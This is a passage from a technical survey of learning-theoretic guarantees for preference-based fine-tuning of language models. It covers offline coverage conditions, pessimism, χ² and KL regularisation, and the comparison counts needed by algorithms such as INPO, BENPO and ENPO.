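A more confident policy makes the next fit more accurate, so errors do not accumulate. Fu and colleagues present this as an explanation of how self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model, but their definitions allow less improvement than the exponential decay suggests. The minimum $c$ includes the initial model, so $\kappa_0$ is at most $1/c$, and the term that decays is never larger than the term that remains. Together, all the rounds after the first can therefore improve the bound by at most a factor of two.

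The confidence $c$ can also be tiny for long responses. If the most likely response has 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, its overall probability is about 0.000027. With γ = 1 and $s$ = 0.5, the bound then gives no guarantee unless each round has more than 150,000 pairs, even ignoring the logarithmic factors. Because $c$ depends on the policies of every round, the theorem assumes that training never lowers the model's confidence too far.

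More importantly, the theorem measures success by confidence, without reference to any outside preference. In the three-response example, exact self-rewarding moves a policy that starts at 80% A to "always A". This is complete success by the theorem's measure, but the policy's exploitability is 0.2.

SPIN, short for self-play fine-tuning, replaces the rater with demonstrations. It treats each expert response in a dataset as the winner and the model's own response to the same prompt as the loser. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, interpret this as a game between the policy and a reward function chosen to distinguish expert responses from the model's. At equilibrium the policy matches the expert, so the method can at best produce imitation. Their analysis assumes that the expert policy and the true reward lie in the classes being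 fitted, and it defines the duality gap with exact averages over the expert's responses. A real dataset often has one demonstration per prompt, and a policy that matched it perfectly would always give that one answer, even if the expert's answers varied. Li and colleagues also note that a demonstration may be no better than the model's current response, in which case labeling it the winner is misleading.

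## Learning the equilibrium from a fixed set of comparisons

SPPO, INPO and Nash Prox collect new judgements in every round on responses from the current policy. Often an engineer has only a dataset collected before training began, which researchers call the offline setting. If that dataset has no comparisons involving a certain response, increasing $n$ by adding comparisons of other responses may reveal nothing about it. Offline theorems therefore always include a condition on coverage.

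### What the data must include

Under single-policy coverage, the data include the responses the equilibrium policy gives. Under unilateral coverage, they also include comparisons between those responses and any response an opponent might give. Unilateral coverage is a much stronger condition, and a small example shows why single-policy coverage is not enough.

Suppose a dataset compares only A with B, and each wins half the time. Because the dataset never compares C with either of them, games with different win rates for C can fit the data equally well.

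| Probability that | A beats B | A beats C | B beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Game 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

"Always A" is an equilibrium policy in game 1, since A ties with B and beats C. In game 2, "always B" is an equilibrium policy, since B ties with A and beats C. The data contain plenty of both A and B, so single-policy coverage holds in both games. But the two games produce the same data, and "always A" has an exploitability of 0.4 in game 2.

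Hedging can reduce the worst-case exploitability but not eliminate it. If a policy gives A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$, an opponent who always answers C beats it by $0.4b-0.1a$ in game 1 and $0.4a-0.1b$ in game 2. These margins average $0.15(1-c)$. In each game, another opponent beats the policy by $0.1c$. The larger of $0.15(1-c)$ and $0.1c$ is always at least 0.06, so every policy has an exploitability of at least 0.06 in one of the games, however many comparisons of A and B it learned from. The policy that achieves 0.06 gives C, which no rater has ever seen, 60% of the time.

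Twenty comparisons of A with C would identify the game more than 99% of the time, and unilateral coverage requires such comparisons.

The example relies on the tie between A and B. If A clearly beat B, "always A" would be the only possible equilibrium policy that uses just A and B, so the coverage assumption alone would identify it. Ties are common enough among good answers, such as two paraphrases. The example also requires general preferences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A and B would have equal scores, so C would have to do equally well against both, which rules out both games.

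Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that single-policy coverage is insufficient in a broader setting, where games have any number of players and several steps, and each player's votes on pairs of recorded games follow a Bradley-Terry model. The proof is a reduction from an earlier result that single-policy coverage is insufficient even when the data record each player's rewards. Anyone who has exact rewards can generate votes from them, so a method that succeeded with votes would also succeed with rewards, which contradicts the earlier result.

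Zhang and colleagues also prove that unilateral coverage is sufficient, but the algorithm in that proof takes too much computation to run. They tested a simpler algorithm in small simulated environments, where adding unskilled play to a dataset of expert demonstrations significantly improved the learned policies. This fits the theory, since expert play alone contains few deviations from good strategies.

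### Pessimism

Ye and colleagues gave the first offline guarantee for the regularised preference game. They warned that a policy obtained by fitting a preference model $\hat P$ and solving the resulting game would exploit the errors in $\hat P$, so their algorithm is pessimistic. It keeps every preference function in the candidate class $\mathcal P$ whose total squared difference from $\hat P$ on the dataset is at most $\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)$. It then scores each policy by its worst-case payoff over the remaining candidates and the opponents, and returns the policy with the best score.

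In the example above, if the two games are the only candidates and there is no KL penalty, this pessimistic method returns the 60% C mixture, which is the best hedge available without the missing comparisons.

The proof shows where unilateral coverage comes in. With high probability the true preference function is among the remaining candidates, so the returned policy $\hat\pi$ does at least as well in the true game as its score. Its score is at least that of the equilibrium policy $\pi^*$, because the algorithm chose the highest. The equilibrium policy's true payoff is at least one half against any opponent. Let $\tilde P$ and $\tilde\pi$ be the candidate and the opponent that are worst for $\pi^*$. Then

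$$\text{exploitability}_\beta(\hat\pi) \le P(\pi^*\succ\tilde\pi) - \tilde P(\pi^*\succ\tilde\pi).$$

The only remaining error is in predicting how the equilibrium policy $\pi^*$ performs against some opponent $\tilde\pi$. Since $\tilde\pi$ could be any policy, the data must cover $\pi^*$ paired with every opponent, but they need not cover $\hat\pi$.

Ye and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient in the bound quoted earlier, here written

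$$C_{\text{uni}} = \max_{\pi'}\;\sup_{P'\in\mathcal P}\;\frac{\big(P'(\pi^*\succ\pi')-\hat P(\pi^*\succ\pi')\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(P'(y\succ y')-\hat P(y\succ y'))^2\big]}.$$

The numerator is the disagreement between two preference functions about a match that involves $\pi^*$, and the denominator is their disagreement on the kind of pairs in the dataset. Suppose the equilibrium policy is "always A", preferences for different pairs of responses are unrelated, and one in a thousand comparisons is between A and C. Then the coefficient is at least 1,000. If the dataset never compares A with C, the coefficient is infinite.

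The number of comparisons needed to reach an exploitability of ε grows like $C_{\text{uni}}/\varepsilon^2$. The 5.4 million comparisons calculated earlier for ε = 0.01 assumed $C_{\text{uni}} = 1$, so a coefficient of 1,000 raises the requirement to 5.4 billion.

Ye and colleagues doubt that the coefficient is small for language models. They cite an earlier training run in which the trained policy's probability for a response was on average more than $e^{25}$ (about 70 billion) times the reference policy's. They also used the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model to collect data for aligning the 2-billion-parameter version, and measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the two. They conclude that the coefficient "probably explodes" in realistic cases, so they turn to methods that collect new comparisons.

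This evidence is indirect. Ratios of probabilities determine the coefficient only if the preference model treats every response as unrelated to the others. A model that generalises well from one response to similar ones could have a far smaller coefficient, because two candidate preference functions that agree on the dataset would also agree elsewhere. Nobody seems to have estimated $C_{\text{uni}}$ for a real preference model. The pessimistic algorithm is also untested on language models. Ye and colleagues implemented only their online method and used ordinary DPO and IPO as offline baselines.

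### A penalty that replaces the confidence set

Searching a set of neural networks for the worst preference function is impractical. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, get the effect of pessimism from a different penalty. They use the χ² divergence from the reference policy,

$$\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]-1,$$

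together with the usual KL term. The χ² divergence averages the probability ratio itself, whereas the KL divergence averages its logarithm, so χ² reacts much more strongly to rare responses. Suppose the reference policy gives a response once in a million draws and a new policy gives it 1% of the time. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, but the χ² divergence is about 100.

The χ² divergence is the right quantity because it directly limits estimation error. Suppose the data consist of pairs drawn from the reference policy, and let $\sigma^2$ be the mean squared error of $\hat P$ on such pairs. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the error in the predicted win rate of $\pi$ against $\pi'$ is at most

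$$\sigma\sqrt{\big(1+\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\big(1+\chi^2(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)} \;\le\; \sigma\Big(1+\tfrac12\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\tfrac12\chi^2(\pi'\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

A penalty of weight $\sigma/2$ on each player's χ² divergence therefore offsets any gain from exploiting errors in $\hat P$, except for a constant $\sigma$. The penalty already accounts for the uncertainty, so there is no need to construct the set of plausible preference functions.

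For general preferences, the method fits a preference model once and then uses it in repeated rounds of regularised self-play. Each round fits the next policy by regression, much as DPO does, except that the ratio plus its logarithm replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio. The method outputs the average iterate. Its guaranteed error in the original game is of order $C_{\text{uni}}/\sqrt n$, where $C_{\text{uni}}$ is now the largest ratio of the probability that $\pi^*$ and an opponent produce a pair of responses to the probability that the reference policy produces that pair. The number of comparisons needed for a given error therefore grows with the square of the coefficient. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can succeed under single-policy coverage alone when preferences are general. If some opponents are poorly covered, their bound worsens gradually, by as much as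 those opponents outperform the well-covered ones.

SPAC, from *Self-Play with Adversarial Critic* (Ji, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), succeeds with single-policy coverage, but it solves a different problem. It trains a policy against a critic that searches for a reward function consistent with the data under which the policy performs poorly. SPAC still assumes that responses have scores, so preferences cannot form cycles and the goal is an optimal policy for one reward function.

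### Why the KL penalty appears to remove the difficulty

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* seems to contradict all this. It proves that single-policy coverage is enough for general preferences, with a number of comparisons that grows like $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$. Its algorithm, which Ye and colleagues had warned against, fits $\hat P$ by maximum likelihood, solves the regularised game that $\hat P$ defines, and returns the solution.

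The proof starts from a simple fact about the regularised game. Any equilibrium policy, and any best reply, is the reference policy with each response reweighted by $\exp(\text{win rate}/\beta)$. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so every weight lies between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$, and so does the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Every policy that could matter therefore satisfies

$$e^{-1/\beta} \le \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \le e^{1/\beta}.$$

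An opponent in this game cannot switch to a response that the reference policy never gives, because the penalty would be infinite. In the opening example, if the reference policy never gives C, both games reduce to the same tie between A and B.

If the reference policy sometimes gives C, the coverage condition requires data on C. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* requires the data to cover a single policy, the reference policy, on both sides of each comparison, whereas in the impossibility results the single covered policy is the equilibrium policy. Data that cover the reference policy against itself also cover every match between policies within the limits above, with a loss of at most a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$. The condition therefore implies unilateral coverage against every opponent that matters in the regularised game, so the paper does not contradict the impossibility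 results.

The condition is easy to meet in one common case. If both responses in every pair come from the reference policy, the coverage coefficient is 1. (The paper defines the coefficient through the frequencies of responses in the dataset, which would make it infinite whenever a possible response is missing. The proof uses the distribution from which the responses were drawn.)

The price is in the constant. The theorem requires

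$$n \ge \frac{8}{\beta}\left(e^{2/\beta}+\frac{4}{\beta^2}\,e^{8/\beta}\right)\frac{C_{\text{ref}}\,\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the coverage coefficient for the reference policy. The first exponential comes from translating errors on the reference policy's responses into errors on other policies' responses. The second comes from the way an error in $\hat P$ changes the opponent's best reply, which the proof bounds through several such translations. With $C_{\text{ref}}=1$, a million candidates, 95% confidence and ε = 0.01, the theorem asks for 1.6 × 10⁸ comparisons at β = 1 and 3 × 10⁴² at β = 0.1. With equal coverage coefficients, this bound beats that of Ye and colleagues only for ε below about 0.0003 at β = 1, and below about 2 × 10⁻³⁸ at β = 0.1. The simulations in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, which concern the online version,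 use values of β from ⅓ to 1. There $e^{1/\beta}$ is at most 20, so they reveal little about small β.

The paper leaves open whether the exponential factors are necessary. Some exponential factor is, at least when the data come from the reference policy. In the earlier example, one response beats every other with certainty but has a reference probability of about $e^{-1/(2\beta)}$. Until that response appears in the data, a learner cannot tell this game from one where the response ties with every other. The equilibrium policy gives this response half the time in the first game and almost never in the second, and at β = 0.01 every policy has a regularised exploitability of at least about 0.006 in one of the two games. The number of comparisons must therefore grow at least as fast as $e^{1/(2\beta)}$. This is still far below $e^{8/\beta}$, so the constant in the exponent may be much larger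 than necessary.

A χ² penalty, with weight β on half the χ² divergence, would replace the exponential upper limit on probability ratios with $1+1/\beta$. At β = 0.1 that is 11, compared with about 22,000 for the KL penalty. A policy under the χ² penalty stays closer to the data, so it can also gain less from a good response that the reference policy rarely gives.

### Stability of the equilibrium

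Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) analyse essentially the same algorithm in *Beyond Pessimism*, with least squares in place of maximum likelihood, and remove the exponential from the constant. They show that the equilibrium of the fitted game is close to the true one if $\hat P$ is accurate for matches that involve $\pi^*$.

In the preference game, the argument takes only a few lines. Let $\hat\pi$ be the equilibrium policy of the fitted regularised game. Repeating the steps of the earlier uniqueness proof with $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$ leaves

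$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)+\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\hat\pi) = \frac1\beta\Big[\hat P(\hat\pi\succ\pi^*)-P(\hat\pi\succ\pi^*)\Big].$$

Two different policies and two different preference functions entered the calculation, but the result depends only on the error in a single win rate, that of $\hat\pi$ against $\pi^*$. Let $e$ be the largest error that $\hat P$ makes in predicting how any one response fares against $\pi^*$. Both preference functions give $\pi^*$ a win rate of one half against itself, so the bracket is at most $e$ times $\|\hat\pi-\pi^*\|_1$, the sum of the absolute differences in probability. By Pinsker's inequality, the left side is at least the square of that sum. Hence

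$$\|\hat\pi-\pi^*\|_1 \le e/\beta.$$

This bound can be nearly exact. In the earlier two-response game, with the estimate off by 0.01 and β = 0.1, the bound is 0.051 and the actual distance is 0.050.

The exploitability of $\hat\pi$ in the true regularised game equals β times its KL divergence from the best reply to it. Both policies reweight the reference policy by win rates against $\hat\pi$, one using $\hat P$ and the other using $P$. These win rates differ by at most $e$ plus the distance just bounded. A KL divergence is at most half the square of the largest difference between the exponents, which gives

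$$\text{exploitability}_\beta(\hat\pi) \le \frac{e^2}{2\beta}\left(1+\frac1\beta\right)^2.$$

The error is squared, which gives the $1/n$ rate. This last step is much looser than the first. In the two-response game it gives a bound of 0.016, over a hundred times the actual exploitability.

The theorem in *Beyond Pessimism* covers regularised zero-sum games in general and bounds the duality gap by a constant times

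$$\left(\frac1\beta+\frac1{\beta^3}\right)\frac{C_{\text{uni}}\,\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The paper describes this as the first offline guarantee for such games that needs no pessimism. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* had already proved the same rate for the preference game in 2025, under the other coverage condition and with the exponential constant.

The new bound has a faster rate but can still require more comparisons. With the constants in the proof, a coverage coefficient of 1, β = 0.1 and the same million candidates, it requires about 7 × 10⁸ comparisons for an exploitability of 0.01, over a hundred times the 5.4 million from the pessimistic bound. It requires fewer only for exploitabilities below about 0.00007. The shorter argument above reduces the new bound's requirement by a factor of about 16, which raises that threshold to roughly 0.001.

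The exponential dependence on β can also return through the coverage coefficient. In the game with the rare winning response, data from the reference policy give a $C_{\text{uni}}$ of about 10²¹ at β = 0.01. The coefficient can be even larger, because *Beyond Pessimism* takes the worst case over all opponents, including those that always give one very unlikely response. If a response has a reference probability of $e^{-300}$ and nothing connects it to other responses, the coefficient is of order $e^{300}$. The regularised game does not seem to require this much coverage, since no best reply gives that response with probability above $e^{1/\beta-300}$. A proof that combined this limit with the stability argument might need less coverage than either paper assumes, but neither paper includes such a proof.

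The second algorithm in *Beyond Pessimism* replaces the exact solution of the fitted game with self-play, using the regularised update and step size schedule of Nash-MD. After $T$ rounds, the last iterate has the same statistical guarantee plus an optimisation error of at most $24/(\beta\sqrt{T+1})$ in the duality gap. At β = 0.1, reducing this term's contribution to exploitability to 0.01 takes about 140 million rounds. The constant-step theorem in *COMAL* applies to the same fitted game and reduces this to about 1,400. The updates on the fitted game are exact in both cases, so the guarantee covers noisy comparisons but not the error of fitting a neural network to each update.

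### Comparing the guarantees

The table leaves out logarithmic factors and the complexity of the model class, which appear in every row.

| Method | Game | What the data must cover | Error after $n$ comparisons | Dependence on β | Computation assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimism with a confidence set | Regularised | Equilibrium policy against every opponent | $\sqrt{C_{\text{uni}}/n}$ | None in the constant | Worst case over preference functions and opponents |
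| Iterative χ² preference optimisation | Original | Equilibrium policy against every opponent | $C_{\text{uni}}/\sqrt n$ | None; the penalty weight depends on $n$ | A regression in each round |
| Solving the fitted game, reference coverage | Regularised | Reference policy against itself | $C_{\text{ref}}/n$ | $e^{8/\beta}/\beta^3$ | Exact solution of the fitted game |
| Solving the fitted game, unilateral coverage | Regularised | Equilibrium policy against every opponent | $C_{\text{uni}}/n$ | $1/\beta^3$ | Exact solution of the fitted game |
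| Self-play on the fitted game | Regularised | Equilibrium policy against every opponent | $C_{\text{uni}}/n$, plus $1/(\beta\sqrt T)$ | $1/\beta^3$ | Exact win rates and updates |

Of the methods in the table, iterative χ² preference optimisation is the closest to something an engineer could run on a language model, and it is the only one with a guarantee for the original game. The $1/n$ rates hold only in the regularised game, because without the penalty the lower bound of order $1/\sqrt n$ from the previous section applies.

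An engineer can check coverage of the reference policy before training, given a record of how the responses were sampled. The rates do not reflect this practical advantage, which unilateral coverage lacks because it depends on the equilibrium policy the algorithm is trying to find. In the opening example, a million comparisons of A with B would determine their win rate to within about 0.001 but would not show that the choice between them depends on C.

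## Learning the equilibrium by asking for new comparisons

An engineer who can query a rater during training can fill such a gap by asking the rater to compare C directly with A and B. The engineer has to choose which comparisons to request, because there are too many possible responses to try them all. SPPO, INPO and Nash Prox compare only responses that the current policy generates. If that policy gives a certain response once in a billion draws, a run with 60,000 pairs has about a 0.01% chance of generating it, so the rater will almost certainly never judge it, however good it is.

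### A better response that never appears

Nan and colleagues construct a game in which INPO fails for this reason. The game has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C. A always beats B, B always beats C, and A ties with C. The reference policy outputs A and C with probability $e^{-1/(4\beta)}$ each, and otherwise outputs B.

Training starts from the reference policy, so nearly every pair in the first round consists of two copies of B. Comparing B with itself provides no information, so INPO's loss on these pairs is the same for every policy. Training on them leaves the policy unchanged, and the next round is no more likely to produce A than the first was.

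With $n$ pairs per round, Nan and colleagues prove that INPO stays at the reference policy for all $T$ rounds with probability at least $1-\delta$ whenever

$$4n(T+1) \le \delta\,e^{1/(4\beta)}.$$

At β = 0.0025, the default in the experiments, the exponential is about 2.7 × 10⁴³. With three rounds of 20,000 pairs each, the condition holds at 95% confidence for every β below about 0.016.

Staying at the reference policy is about as bad as possible in the original game, where "always A" beats it almost every time. In the regularised game, an opponent who always answers A incurs a penalty of 0.25, so the reference policy's exploitability is about 0.25. The proof establishes a much smaller figure, about 0.015 at β = 0.0025. The paper calls this a constant, although it depends on β.

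The failure comes entirely from replacing exact win rates with sampled pairs. Exact updates raise the odds of every response that does well, however rare it is. With the default settings (η = 133 and β = 0.0025), two exact updates would move the policy in this game from almost always giving B to almost always giving A.

The result is a worst case in two respects. First, the construction makes A rarer as β falls, whereas in practice the reference policy is fixed and a weaker penalty only allows rarer responses to matter. Second, nothing connects the three responses. A language model rarely gives the same long response twice, and training on the responses it does give also changes the probabilities of others. That may raise the probability of a good response that has never appeared, or lower it. The game therefore does not show that INPO usually gets stuck. It shows that no guarantee for INPO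 can avoid the exponential without an assumption about how the model generalises. (The paper's summary puts the requirement at order $e^{1/\beta}$, but the proof gives only $e^{1/(4\beta)}$. At β = 0.0025 that is the difference between $e^{400}$ and $e^{100}$.)

### Choosing an opponent for what it would reveal

Ye and colleagues had already proposed finding such responses with two policies. The main policy is the equilibrium of the regularised game under the current fitted preference model. The other is an exploring opponent, chosen to make the outcome of its comparisons with the main policy as uncertain as possible.

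To measure uncertainty, consider all the candidate preference functions in the class $\mathcal P$. Let $z_t$ be the pair compared at step $t$, and define

$$u_t^2 = \min\left\{1,\; \sup_{P,P'\in\mathcal P}\frac{\big(P(z_t)-P'(z_t)\big)^2}{\lambda+\sum_{s<t}\big(P(z_s)-P'(z_s)\big)^2}\right\}.$$

The numerator measures how much two candidates disagree about the new pair, and the sum in the denominator measures how much they disagree about the pairs already compared. The small constant λ prevents division by zero. The ratio is large when the old comparisons could not separate the two candidates but the new one could.

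The eluder dimension $d$ is the largest value that $u_1^2+\dots+u_T^2$ can reach over all sequences of $T$ pairs. Roughly, it counts how often the next comparison can still be a surprise. If comparing one pair tells us nothing about the others and $\lambda = 1$, the first comparison of a pair adds 1, the second adds ½, the third adds ⅓, and so on. Three pairs compared 100 times each give a total of about 16. With 1,000 responses there are 499,500 pairs, and the first comparison of each adds 1. If the preferences depend linearly on $k$ unknown numbers, the total grows only like $k\log T$, however many responses there are. For neural networks, the total can be very large.

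A regret bound follows from the eluder dimension. With high probability, the fitted model's error on the pair $z_t$ is at most $\sqrt{\gamma}\,u_t$, where γ is about $4\ln(2T|\mathcal P|/\delta)$. The exploring opponent has the largest uncertainty of all opponents, so the same bound holds for the error in predicting how any other opponent would do against the main policy. The main policy's exploitability is at most that error. The squares of the $T$ errors sum to at most $\gamma d$, so the errors sum to at most $\sqrt{\gamma d\,T}$.

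This is why the regret bound of Ye and colleagues is of order $\sqrt T$. The bound has no exponential dependence on $1/\beta$, because an opponent chosen for its uncertainty can give a response that the reference policy almost never gives. But their algorithm needs a fitted preference model and a minimax oracle.

### Why the penalty squares the error

The argument above treats exploitability as proportional to the estimation error, so it does not use the squared error in the regularised game. Lee and colleagues derive the squared error from two inequalities.

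Let $\hat\pi$ be the equilibrium of the fitted regularised game, and let $\tilde\pi$ be the strongest opponent of $\hat\pi$ in the true regularised game. Let $X$ be the exploitability of $\hat\pi$, and let $e$ be the fitted model's largest error in predicting a response's win rate against $\hat\pi$.

In the fitted game $\tilde\pi$ cannot score above one half against $\hat\pi$. Its advantage in the true game is therefore at most the error in its predicted win rate. Both the fitted and the true preferences give $\hat\pi$ a win rate of one half against itself, so an error can matter only to the extent that $\tilde\pi$ differs from $\hat\pi$:

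$$X \le e\,\|\tilde\pi-\hat\pi\|_1.$$

The penalty supplies an inequality in the other direction. Since $\tilde\pi$ is the best reply, and the payoff falls away from the best reply at least as fast as a parabola,

$$X \ge \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|\tilde\pi-\hat\pi\|_1^2.$$

Combining the two gives

$$X \le \frac{2e^2}{\beta}.$$

When the error is small, the best reply stays close to $\hat\pi$ and so can exploit only a small part of the error. Without the penalty, the best reply may put all its probability on a single response even if the gain is tiny. Then only the first inequality still holds, and the bound is proportional to $e$.

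Here we measure the error against $\hat\pi$, which the learner can sample from, instead of against the true equilibrium policy, which the offline argument in the previous section used and the learner does not know. The resulting bound is also tighter. In the two-response game with β = 0.1 and an estimate off by 0.01, the bound is 0.0005, compared with 0.016 from the offline argument, and the actual exploitability is 0.000125.

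Lee and colleagues state their version for preferences determined by a single matrix of features, and Nan and colleagues extend it to any preference function under the KL penalty. For the matrix model, with $d$ now the number of features, Lee and colleagues prove that greedy sampling has regret of order

$$\min\left\{\frac{d^4(\log T)^2}{\beta\,C_{\min}},\; d^2\sqrt{\frac{T}{C_{\min}}}\right\},$$

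up to further logarithmic factors. The constant $C_{\min}$ depends on the set of responses and comes from an assumption that they cover the features well. With 100 features, β = 0.1, $C_{\min}=1$ and the hidden factors ignored, the logarithmic expression becomes the smaller one only after about 2 × 10¹⁶ comparisons.

The other algorithm first uses a block of comparisons to estimate the matrix, then plays the equilibrium of that estimate for the rest of the run. If the matrix has rank $2r$, the regret is of order $\sqrt{rT/\beta}/C_{\min}^2$. This bound has no explicit dependence on the number of features, but it grows faster with $T$.

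Nan and colleagues list the logarithmic result among those that still have a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ under the KL penalty, but the stated bound contains only $1/\beta$. The exponential may enter through $C_{\min}$. With a weak KL penalty, the policies being played can give some responses a probability as low as $e^{-1/\beta}$ times the reference policy's, and comparisons sampled from such policies would cover some features very poorly.

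### What greedy sampling gains and pays

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* dispenses with the exploring opponent. In each round, the algorithm draws one response from the equilibrium of the fitted game and one from the reference policy, asks for a vote, refits the preference model by maximum likelihood and solves the game again. Its regret is of order

$$e^{1/\beta}\,d\,\log(|\mathcal P|\,T/\delta),$$

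where $d$ is again the eluder dimension. According to the paper, this is the first logarithmic regret bound for general preferences.

The learner explores by sampling responses from the reference policy. No relevant policy gives any response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as often as the reference policy does, so continued sampling will eventually produce every relevant response.

The bound can take many comparisons to improve on one of order $\sqrt T$, because its factor $e^{1/\beta}$ grows quickly as β shrinks. This factor is 2.7 at β = 1, about 22,000 at β = 0.1 and about 5 × 10¹⁷³ at β = 0.0025. If we ignore all other factors, the improvement at β = 0.1 begins only after about 3 × 10¹¹ comparisons.

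The exponential constant partly reflects comparisons that greedy sampling actually needs. In the three-response game above, greedy sampling also has to wait for the reference policy to produce A, which takes around $e^{1/(4\beta)}$ comparisons unless the fitted model happens to favour A without evidence. *Beyond Pessimism* could avoid the exponential constant by assuming that the data already had unilateral coverage, but an online algorithm has to collect the comparisons that provide this coverage.

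### BENPO: one well-chosen comparison per round

BENPO, one of two theoretical algorithms that Nan and colleagues propose, combines deliberate exploration with the squared error. Like greedy sampling, it refits the preference model and solves the regularised game in every round, then draws one response $y_t$ from the solution. For the second response, it searches all possible responses to the prompt for the one whose comparison with $y_t$ is most uncertain, as measured by $u_t$. It then collects one vote on that pair.

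In the three-response game, BENPO would compare B with A within a few hundred rounds for any value of β, because the uncertainty about that pair stays at its maximum until the two are compared.

The proof uses the squared bound for each round, and the eluder dimension limits the sum of the squares. The total exploitability is of order

$$\frac{d\,\log(T|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{\beta}.$$

Nan and colleagues describe BENPO as the first algorithm for preference games to achieve logarithmic regret without a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ while using the standard KL penalty and allowing general classes of preference function. An earlier algorithm by Nayak and colleagues (2025) also avoids this factor, but only for linear preference functions.

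Each round uses a single vote, so the constants in the proof directly give the number of comparisons needed. With a million candidate preference functions, 95% confidence and the very optimistic assumption that $d = 1$, the mixture of all rounds' policies has a regularised exploitability of at most 0.01 after about 520,000 comparisons at β = 0.1, or about 23 million at β = 0.0025.

The older first-order argument also applies to BENPO. It gives a bound of order $\sqrt T$, which requires about 2.7 million comparisons for any β. At β = 0.0025, this is fewer than the logarithmic bound requires for this target. With these constants, the logarithmic bound requires fewer comparisons only when the target exploitability is below β/2.

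These numbers are modest for this literature, but nobody can run BENPO on a language model. Each round requires a minimax oracle, as well as a search over every possible response and, for each response, over pairs of candidate preference functions. Nan and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can achieve logarithmic regret without a minimax oracle.

### ENPO: exploration without a minimax oracle

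Their main algorithm, ENPO, fits each new policy directly by regression on log-probability ratios and needs neither a minimax oracle nor a fitted preference model. The regression is similar to INPO's, with two additions.

The one-round theorem for DNO does not control how much the fitted policy undervalues the responses of some future opponent. The additions address this shortfall, which ENPO's analysis splits into two parts. The first is the shortfall on the current policy's own responses, and the second is the shortfall on the opponent's responses minus the first.

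To control the first part, ENPO adds a term to the loss that rewards the new policy for giving a high probability to responses recently sampled from the old one, which keeps the two policies close. XPO, an exploratory version of DPO by Xie and colleagues (2025), adds a similar term with the opposite sign. It lowers the probability of responses drawn from the reference policy, which pushes the learner towards untried ones. ENPO instead uses a separate policy to explore.

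That separate policy, the explorer, controls the second part. ENPO looks for an alternative to the current policy that the collected pairs provide little evidence against, and for an explorer whose responses would reveal where those two policies disagree. The criterion is a ratio like $u_t^2$, with policies' log-probability ratios in place of preference functions. Each pair in the next round combines a response from the explorer with one from an earlier policy.

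With high probability, the regret is at most

$$\frac{1+2e^{\eta(2V+1)}}{\eta}\left(\frac{V}{\beta}+20\sqrt{S\lambda T}\right), \qquad \eta=\frac{2\beta}{1+4\beta^2}, \qquad \lambda = 16\left(1+\frac{V^2+1}{\beta^2}\right)L^2.$$

Here $L$ is logarithmic in $T$, $1/\delta$ and the number of candidate policies, and $S$ has the same role as the eluder dimension. The theorem assumes that no two candidate policies differ by more than $V/\beta$ in the log-probability of any response. It also requires the exact update of every candidate policy to be a candidate itself, except close to the equilibrium. Its regret compares all rounds with a single fixed opponent, so the guarantee applies to the mixture of policies or to the best round.

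The bound grows like $\sqrt T$ and contains no $e^{1/\beta}$. Nan and colleagues present it as the first such result for an iterative method of this kind. It answers Lee and colleagues' question of whether efficient algorithms could rely on mirror-descent updates alone.

A lemma in the proof also shows that the ordinary regularised update, when computed exactly, can use a step size $\eta$ of up to $4\beta/(1+4\beta^2)$ and still shrink the divergence from equilibrium by a factor of $1-\eta\beta$ per round. At β = 0.1, this cuts the number of rounds needed to reach a divergence of 0.1 from the 400 calculated earlier to about 100.

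The guarantee requires many comparisons because the opponent changes in every round, and ENPO re-estimates the win rate of every response it has collected against the newest policy. In round $t$ the dataset contains about $t^2$ responses, and each is compared with $t$ opponents. That makes about $t^3$ comparisons in the round and about $T^4/4$ over $T$ rounds. If the regret were exactly $\sqrt T$, an exploitability of 0.01 would take 10,000 rounds and 2.5 × 10¹⁵ comparisons, in line with the $1/\varepsilon^8$ growth derived earlier. This total is calculated from the batch sizes and does not appear in the paper. Nan and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the batches.

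The constants make the guarantee far weaker. Both $1/\eta$ and $\sqrt\lambda$ grow like $1/\beta$, so the regret bound grows like $1/\beta^2$ and the number of comparisons needed grows like $1/\beta^{16}$. At β = 0.0025, with $V = S = 1$, a million candidate policies and 95% confidence, the guaranteed exploitability falls below one half only after about 6 × 10¹⁹ rounds, or 3 × 10⁷⁸ comparisons.

That is more than the 2.7 × 10⁴³ in the lower bound for INPO. By the same arithmetic, INPO's exponential lower bound exceeds ENPO's requirement only when β is below about 0.0013. ENPO may need far fewer comparisons than its bound, and INPO may need far more than its lower bound on some other game. The theorem shows that ENPO's requirement grows more slowly as β shrinks, but it is not evidence that ENPO needs fewer comparisons than INPO at the default setting.

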